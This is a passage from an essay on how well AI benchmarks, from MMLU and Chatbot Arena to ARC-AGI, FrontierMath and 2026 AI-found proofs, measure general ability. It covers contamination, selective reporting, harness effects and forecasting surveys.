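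ChatGPT was already in wide use when they wrote, but they set it aside because its scores were too low. It scored 58% on a task about causes and effects, without the training on each SuperGLUE task that helped specialised systems score up to 99.4%. The leaderboard would have placed ChatGPT near the bottom, although it was the most widely useful language system of its time.

### MMLU

MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. They designed it to measure the knowledge a model had picked up from ordinary training text. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and online workers without special knowledge scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated from real exam results that experts, each answering in their own field, would score 89.8%.

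OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and that December Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0%, above the expert score of 89.8%. No single person could have reached the expert score, since nobody is an expert in all 57 subjects. The comparison is even less informative about whether a model can do an expert's job, because that job rarely consists of choosing among four answers. But both models were general-purpose, and people were already using GPT-4 to write, program and translate. Their gains on MMLU came with a real increase in usefulness, which was not true of the top SuperGLUE systems.

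MMLU scores were also nearing the highest level the test could reliably measure. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of MMLU questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% contained errors, such as a wrong official answer. Above about 90%, a model's score depends partly on whether its answers match the errors in the answer key.

### Shortcuts, contamination and selective reporting

One of GLUE's tasks contained a pattern that gave away answers. The task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program that was given only the second sentence. It got 53% right, compared with about a third for guessing, and 67% on an older set of the same kind. The workers who wrote the sentences tended to use words like "nobody" and "never" for contradictions, and the program had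 learned to use those words to pick its answers.

Image models use shortcuts too. The official ImageNet label often does not name what people consider the main object in a picture. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that models still chose the official label for such pictures far more often than chance, so they must have relied on quirks of the dataset that people do not notice.

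Contamination can raise a score much further. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues took a small open model that scored 54.8% on MMLU and trained it on reworded copies of the test questions. Its score rose to 85.9%, close to GPT-4's. Standard checks, which search training data for identical strings of words, did not catch the reworded copies.

This shows what contamination can do, but not how common it is in practice. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI investigated that by writing about 1,200 new school mathematics problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the most advanced ones showed little or no drop. Contamination had inflated some scores, but it could not explain why the leading models were so good at school mathematics.

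Selective reporting can make a model look better without changing the model. Google's 90.0% for Gemini Ultra came from a method in which the model produced 32 worked answers to a question and, if enough of them agreed, gave the most common one. Google's publicity compared this with GPT-4's 86.4%, which came from a single answer after five examples. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with that simpler method, below GPT-4. Google's technical report included all these numbers, but the headlines did not.

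*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The votes are used to give each model a chess-style rating. The researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies were rated 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. A company that entered both and published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

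Some companies could do this many times over. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. If 27 equally good versions had the same margin of error as the identical copies, about 21 points either way, the highest-scoring one would be rated about 22 points too high on average. A 22-point lead means winning only 53% of votes against the lower-rated model, which few users would notice, but it can move a model several places up a crowded table. Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which ranked second. When the organisers tested the version that the public could download, it ranked 32nd.

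Companies also receive the questions that visitors ask. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's final training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the same concern about models fitted to the formats and subjects favoured on the Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* lists several Cohere employees as authors, and Cohere's models compete on the Arena. The organisers disputed the paper's conclusions, arguing that a company that chooses to enter fewer models is not being treated unfairly, but the experiment with the identical copies does not depend on that argument.

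### Can any benchmark stand for general ability?

Better data would remove many of these faults, but it would not answer the objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Deborah Raji and four colleagues. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. After many rooms, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

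Raji and her colleagues argue that every dataset is a finite collection that particular people made from particular sources. To represent general ability, it would have to be a fair sample of all tasks, but nobody can list all tasks. In practice, researchers choose tasks for which data already exist. GLUE and SuperGLUE nevertheless became general markers of progress in language processing. Raji and her colleagues recommend testing specific, clearly described skills and studying errors as well as scores.

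They are right that no benchmark can certify general ability, but this does not make scores uninformative about it. A driving test covers a tiny part of what can happen on the road, yet people who fail it are worse drivers on average than people who pass. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, makes a similar leap from the possibility that a system passes a test by a method specific to that test. A success can still make it more probable that the system uses a general method, as in the Bayesian example at the start.

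The largest check of benchmark quality so far is a review by 29 experts. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, led from the University of Oxford, examined 445 language-model benchmarks from major conferences:

- 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
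- 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their test measured the right thing.
- Only 16.0% used error margins or statistical tests to compare models.

The problem behind the last figure is the easiest to fix and perhaps the most embarrassing. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way, so many announced records could be luck. But the review counts every benchmark equally, including many that hardly anyone uses, so its percentages do not describe the few that make headlines.

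In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge often ranked the models in much the same way, although a test that measures reasoning should agree more with other reasoning tests than with knowledge tests. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

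Scores on one widely reported test of social bias turned out to reflect reasoning ability. In one question, Maria and John both go to the gym, and the model has to say which one is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and a model that reasons well can score well even if it is prejudiced. Companies often report no other bias test for a new model, so a good score may reassure people about the model's bias without having measured it.

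### The case for benchmarks

Desai and colleagues' results can also be used to defend the benchmarks. If tests with different names rank models similarly, the names do not describe separate skills well, but a model that scores high on one test is likely to do well on the others. It is an open question how far this pattern holds for the general-purpose models of 2024 to 2026.

Benchmarks also make it easier to compare methods. Deep Blue was hard to interpret because there was no second successful program to compare it with. In ImageNet, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) emphasises, every team trained on the same data and faced the same hidden test, so their designs were directly comparable. No team using hand-designed features had got its error below 25%. Within a year of AlexNet's victory, many teams had copied its approach and got well below that level, which was far better evidence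 for the method than a single win by one machine would have been.

The methods then spread. ResNet's main idea was to let information skip past layers of the network, which made much deeper networks trainable. AlphaGo Zero's network used the same idea, and so do the language models behind ChatGPT. In 2019 Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 networks trained on ImageNet on 12 other sets of pictures. Networks that did better on ImageNet tended to do better on the other sets, with a correlation of at least 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. Someone who concluded in 2012 that learned features would take over computer vision was right.

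### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

He had some evidence. Programs had passed the human figure on ImageNet the year before, and later that month a Google team published a program, first trained on ImageNet, that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs about as well as eye specialists. But no program had come close to handling the range of scans that a radiologist reads. And when Alexander Ke and colleagues compared 16 network designs on chest X-rays in 2021, they found no relationship between a design's accuracy on the X-rays and its accuracy on ImageNet.

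The five-year period ended in 2021 and the ten-year period in November 2026. Radiologists did not become redundant. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and average pay was about $520,000, up 48% since 2015.

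AI did enter radiology. By mid-2025 American regulators had authorised more than 900 AI products for the field, about three quarters of the medical AI products on their list. In a 2024 survey by the European Society of Radiology, 48% of respondents used AI at work, up from 20% in 2018, though only about 2% of the members contacted responded. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 80,000 women, AI cut doctors' mammogram readings by 44% without missing more cancers at screening.

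Hinton told the *Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Swedish trial supports him on the direction. But his advice was about jobs, and radiologists also decide which scans to do, carry out procedures and discuss findings with other doctors. Demand for scans has also grown, so reading them faster does not necessarily reduce the number of radiologists needed.

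It is hard to say how much ImageNet contributed to the mistake. The reason Hinton gave in 2016 was that a program could learn from far more scans than any doctor sees. His forecast is also only one example, though a famous one. Following it would still have meant fewer new radiologists during a shortage. An American doctor who began specialist training in 2016 typically finished in 2021, the year in which Hinton had expected machines to be better.

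## General-purpose models on prestige problems, 2024 to 2026

Deep Blue's chips could play only chess, and the systems at the top of the SuperGLUE table needed separate training for each task. Since late 2024, most systems that set records on famous tests have been general-purpose models, or unreleased versions of models that companies sell for writing, programming and research. The old objection that a team built its system for the test therefore needs checking case by case. Specialised engineering can still enter through the training data or through the harness, the software that passes the model its task, stores its notes and gives it tools.

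### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a contest built around the test. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and its successor GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

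In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%, making 1,024 attempts at each task and writing an average of 57 million tokens, or word fragments, per task. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, called the result a genuine breakthrough in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) but said that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI).

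ARC Prize now estimates that the smaller run cost $26 per task and the larger $4,560. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the next version of the test, gave $200 and $20,000. ARC Prize had no price for the preview itself, so it based its estimates on the prices of related models and revised them when better comparisons appeared. Having a person do the work cost about $5 per task.

OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training tasks. An OpenAI researcher said that these tasks were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the company had done no further tuning for the test. ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without them, so it could not tell how much they helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% or 53%, depending on how long it reasoned. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI had not trained this version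 directly on ARC-AGI. It was also a different model with less computing power, so its lower score does not show how much the training tasks had helped the preview.

Later versions of the test were harder for models but still easy for people. Each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two members of the public. ARC-AGI-3 (Chollet, 2026) replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the goal and the rules.

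| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, larger run | 87.5% | – | – |
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% | – |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0.4% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Later in 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | – | – | 62.7% |
| Later in 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | – | – | 99.9% |

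The spring figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the July figures come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. The best models scored below 1% in March 2026, and within nine months one of them had solved nearly all the games.

The last two rows show how much a harness can matter. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's own features also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort with these features, while its scores in the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. OpenAI built the features for long conversations in general, so they are not specialised engineering in the way that Deep Blue's chips were. Tycho, a harness that outside developers built for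 these games, reached 100% on the public demonstration games in July for $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, but that result is much weaker evidence about the model inside it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compared the model with about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's features, the model needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves even after models learned to finish the games. ARC Prize again declined to call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

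### FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%.

Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians had not known this. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. It also said it was preparing a separate set that OpenAI could not see. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, although this was the same weaker version that had done worse on ARC-AGI.

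A company that sees a test can learn which kinds of mathematics to train its models for, even if it doesn't train them on the test itself. OpenAI's access was therefore a good reason to discount the first result, but it doesn't explain the later ones. In January 2026 Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest group of problems, and the model did better on those OpenAI hadn't seen than on those it had. By March, GPT-5.4 Pro was solving half of the main collection and 38% of the hardest group.

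### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly a thousand specialists, in subjects from classics to chemistry. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025. They accepted a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong, and those models scored below 10% on the finished test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% in November 2025, and Anthropic reported 56.8% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, without web search or other tools.

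In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions and estimated that 29% of the official answers conflicted with published research. The test's makers did their own review and estimated about 18% for those subjects. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element that may not be a gas. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second.

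The makers kept only questions that models missed, which would have raised the error rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. Models rarely give the same wrong answer as the specialist, so assume all 50 faulty questions remain too. The finished test has 240 questions, and 21% of them are faulty, compared with 5% of the submissions. Any test filtered this way will have a larger share of faulty questions than the submissions did.

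The models tested on this exam are general-purpose, and their gains are too large for faulty questions to explain. As with MMLU, the errors matter more as scores rise. If the answer key is wrong on 18% of the questions in a subject, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 82%, and one that scores 90% has probably learned the key's mistakes.

### Gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

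In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 human contestants won. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed people to translate the problems into the formal language Lean.

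OpenAI's final push for the International Mathematical Olympiad took three researchers two months, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview published by an investor in the company. The team used general reinforcement learning methods instead of working for years on mathematics alone, and relied on OpenAI's existing training systems. The model's response to the sixth problem was that it had no answer. DeepMind prepared its model more directly by giving it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its model's proofs.

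Neither model was for sale. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model that was, earned only 31% of the points in a test by the academic project MathArena, too few for a bronze medal. The researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then built a harness that made Gemini 2.5 Pro check and revise its own proofs, and with it the model solved five problems. This engineering was fairly general, since checking and revising also helps with proofs outside the Olympiad.

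Olympiad problems have short solutions, which the organisers know in advance. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* listed abilities that such tests could not measure, including making interesting conjectures and applying techniques from one field to a seemingly unrelated one. Unsolved research problems come closer to testing these abilities.

### What the models proved in 2026

First Proof, an early trial in February 2026, used ten research problems that their authors had solved without yet publishing the solutions. OpenAI reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had run an internal model on all ten. It judged that at least five of the proofs were probably correct. It had initially been confident in a sixth, but changed its mind after experts looked at it. Models then began to solve problems that nobody had solved before.

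**The unit distance conjecture.** When n points are placed on a suitable square grid, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows slightly faster than n. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points on a plane does much better: for any positive number ε, the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. On 20 May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed positive δ, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof.

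The **Jacobian conjecture** concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches volume near a given point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map must undo the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Checking the counterexample takes little more than calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

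**Linear programming and the Hirsch conjecture.** Linear programming means finding the best solution under constraints such as limited time or materials. The possible solutions form a polyhedron, a many-sided shape, and the widely used simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions always has a path of at most n − d edges between any two corners. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, so the limit is three edges, which is enough. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only 5%. Researchers then asked whether any polynomial in n and d could serve as a limit.

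On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's proof that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. The conjecture states that the shortest path along the edges of a polytope between any two vertices has a length bounded by a polynomial in the polytope's dimension and number of facets. Its failure means that the simplex method cannot always be fast, whichever rule it uses to choose edges. On the same day, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves any linear program in a number of arithmetic steps that depends on the number of variables and constraints, but not on the number of digits in the input. Kalai (2026) wrote in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that AI had produced major results in all areas of mathematics, many of them on questions he had posed or studied.

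The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, says that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from a standard estimate. In October an internal OpenAI model proved a weaker result that limits this difference to roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, these limits are about 10^14 and 10^8, ignoring smaller factors.

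Alpöge found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed it within a day. They checked that the formal statement matched the hypothesis and that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement. They then ran the exported proof through several independent checking programs, two of which have been proved never to accept a false proof.

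Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge did not write a conventional paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet know why the proof works or whether its ideas will help with other problems.

**The invariant subspace problem.** A square matrix of complex numbers always maps at least one line through the origin into itself. The invariant subspace problem was whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with an operator that has no such subspace. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that an internal model had found the argument, that Anthropic's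 researchers had confirmed it, and that a formal version had passed computer proof checkers.

### Human help and failed attempts

| Result in 2026 | Known human help | Known attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Not described in detail | No count reported |
| Jacobian conjecture | A mathematician ran the model on a problem that a colleague had suggested | No count reported |
| OpenAI's October collection | Usually one prompt to one agent | 372 problems with results, out of about 4,000 |
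| Riemann hypothesis | Months of expert guidance | At least one published failure |
| Hirsch conjecture and linear programming | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Invariant subspace problem | Researchers confirmed the argument | No count reported |

All six rows involve general-purpose models, but the amount of human help differed greatly. On the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge had Claude start with an easier setting, then moved to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude proposed a vital step near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is the most famous achievement on the list, but it is a poorer guide to what a model does alone than the October collection. OpenAI said that most results in that collection came from a single prompt, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results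 on major math problems* (2026).

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that OpenAI had not said how much computing the model used on the Hirsch conjecture, what instructions it received or how much researchers steered it. Without these details, outsiders can't judge how easily the same system could solve something else, though the omission doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

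Companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely mention the failures, so readers usually can't calculate a success rate. One exception is the October collection, for which OpenAI published statistics on the problems it had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, calculated that the model had produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems tried. Lean certificates covered 42% of the 372. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

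Counting failed attempts also raises the cost of each result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost OpenAI about 11 times that, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000. That is still very cheap for an open problem in mathematics, but some results took far more. OpenAI did not obtain its October result on the zeta function through the standard procedure, and in September it spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

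Selection can mislead people about how reliable a model is, but it cannot create a valid proof. If a thousand people each predict ten coin tosses, one of them will probably get all ten right by luck, but lucky guesses don't produce a 57-page proof that passes a checker. The 91% of problems without a result are good evidence that the October model usually failed on problems of this difficulty, but they do not weaken the evidence that it could sometimes succeed where mathematicians had not.

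The one published failure on the Riemann hypothesis also shows how quickly a correct verdict can become outdated. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and that Claude had failed but had produced a new result about related questions. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Alpöge announced the proof three months later.

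### Why nobody can contaminate an open problem

Training data cannot include the answer to a problem that is truly unsolved. Even a model trained on every paper on the subject would still have to find a step that mathematicians who knew the same literature had missed. Open problems also have no answer key that could contain errors, and no solutions on which a company could tune a model.

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that listed them as open, replied that the label meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers with the solutions, which was a useful literature search but not a discovery. The same mistake is very unlikely with the Riemann hypothesis, since a published proof would have made its author famous.

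When people and machines work on the same problem at the same time, unpublished human work can also make it hard to establish whose idea came first. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were already working on Navier–Stokes when OpenAI announced its solution, and that they later published a stronger one.

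In the Bayesian example at the start, success was most informative when the rules made specialised engineering nearly useless. Open problems come close to that case, especially when one model solves problems in many branches of mathematics. Solving them is strong evidence of ability that transfers within mathematics, but whether it transfers further is a separate question. Williams considers it possible that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. A computer can check a proof, unlike a wedding plan, so a model can practise on millions of mathematical problems and learn from reliable feedback.

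### Broader measures of useful work

The evaluation group METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR first times people on a range of tasks, most of them in software. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which in simplified form is

P = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

Here P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and β sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is one half.

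*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025, and METR found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and they were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

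A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can reliably replace a person for 27 hours. If β is 1, an invented but plausible value, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Driverless cars had the same gap between impressive demonstrations and dependable service. The gap matters less in software, where a person can often test the result and ask the model to try again.

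Trials of developer productivity measure how using AI affects people's own work. In an early trial of GitHub Copilot, programmers who had the tool finished a small, standard exercise 56% faster. METR's 2025 trial was closer to ordinary work. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks from large software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to save 24% of their time and still believed afterwards that it had saved 20%.

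METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. Many programmers refused to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. The tools have improved a great deal since then.

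Tests on paid freelance work cover more kinds of jobs. SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used about 1,400 software jobs that had paid freelancers a total of $1 million. The best model at the time failed most of them. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

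That was three months after the Olympiad gold medals. It would have been badly wrong at the time to infer from the medals that models could do most professional work on a computer. However, these freelance scores are for 2025 models and should not be used to estimate what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do.

AI research is another test of usefulness, and the laboratories have strong reasons to automate it. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing and its own larger investment.

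Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true, because a laboratory may need more and more help from AI to keep up a steady pace if each improvement is harder to find than the last. But the October report deserves more weight on whether progress had sped up by then, because it contained measurements and Kavukcuoglu's remark was general.

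### Do all the scores measure one thing?

If models that score high on one test also tend to score high on others, a headline result on one test helps predict a model's other scores. Statisticians check for this pattern by looking for a common factor, a single number for each model that explains as much of the variation in scores as possible.

Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto did this in 2024 for language models on standard benchmarks. One factor accounted for about 80% of the variation. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues had compared 29 models on 27 tasks and needed three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, to account for 82%. In late 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed newer models and again found one large general factor. A second, smaller factor distinguished models that were good at long tasks with tools but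 weaker at vision and mathematics. He named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models scored highest on it.

The larger the common factor, the better a headline result predicts a model's scores on other tests. Suppose the factor accounts for 80% of the variation on every test, so that scores on any two tests have a correlation of 0.8. If scores follow a bell curve, a model one standard deviation above average on a famous test has about a 91% chance of being above average on another. If the factor accounts for only half of the variation, the chance falls to 72%, so the headline result is still useful evidence but would be wrong about more than one test in four.

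These calculations assume that nobody has prepared a model specifically for the famous test. Such preparation can break the link between that test and the others, as it did for the specialised SuperGLUE systems. The researchers could analyse only existing tests, most of which consist of short questions with definite answers. A factor common to 20 such tests may not extend to managing a project or caring for a patient. Rankings can also agree because the tests share an answer format, as Desai and colleagues found.

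A common factor also describes how models differ from one another, not how much any of them can do. The best model at mathematics may well be the best at freelance work too, as the factor would predict, and still fail at most of the jobs, as the leading systems did in 2025. A single famous result is therefore quite useful for choosing between two models, but anyone deciding whether to give either one a particular job needs to test it on that job.

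## How forecasters did, 1972 to 2026

In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. In 2022 no system matched an adult in every area, so only the last group was right. Most respondents were too optimistic, though less so than Simon or Good.

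According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London, so they may have been more hopeful about AI than their colleagues. He did not ask respondents how sure they were of their answers.

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. One collection of published forecasts contains only three from 1971 to 1992, all based on extrapolating the growth of computing power. AI boomed in the early 1980s, but the excitement was mainly about expert systems. One of these helped a computer manufacturer configure orders and saved it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Researchers who remembered the 1960s tried to restrain the enthusiasm. At a panel in 1984, Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations could end in an "AI Winter".

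Muehlhauser knew of no other survey about human-level AI until 2005, so surveys cannot show whether Deep Blue's victory changed experts' forecasts.

Published forecasts can't fill the gap, because they are not a fair sample. Of the 65 in the collection, 46 came from three sources: the first AI researchers, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Most early AI papers gave no forecast, and sceptics may have had less reason to write one down. One sceptic on record is John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, who replied that he was "not at all converted" after McCarthy argued for more optimism at a 1961 discussion.

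### Surveys of researchers since 2012

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known series of surveys. It asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the next two. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an earlier survey whose definition only required machines to do most jobs as well as a typical person.

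| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | About 31% | 2040–2050 | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, June–August 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 | About 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

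For the AI Impacts figures, each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

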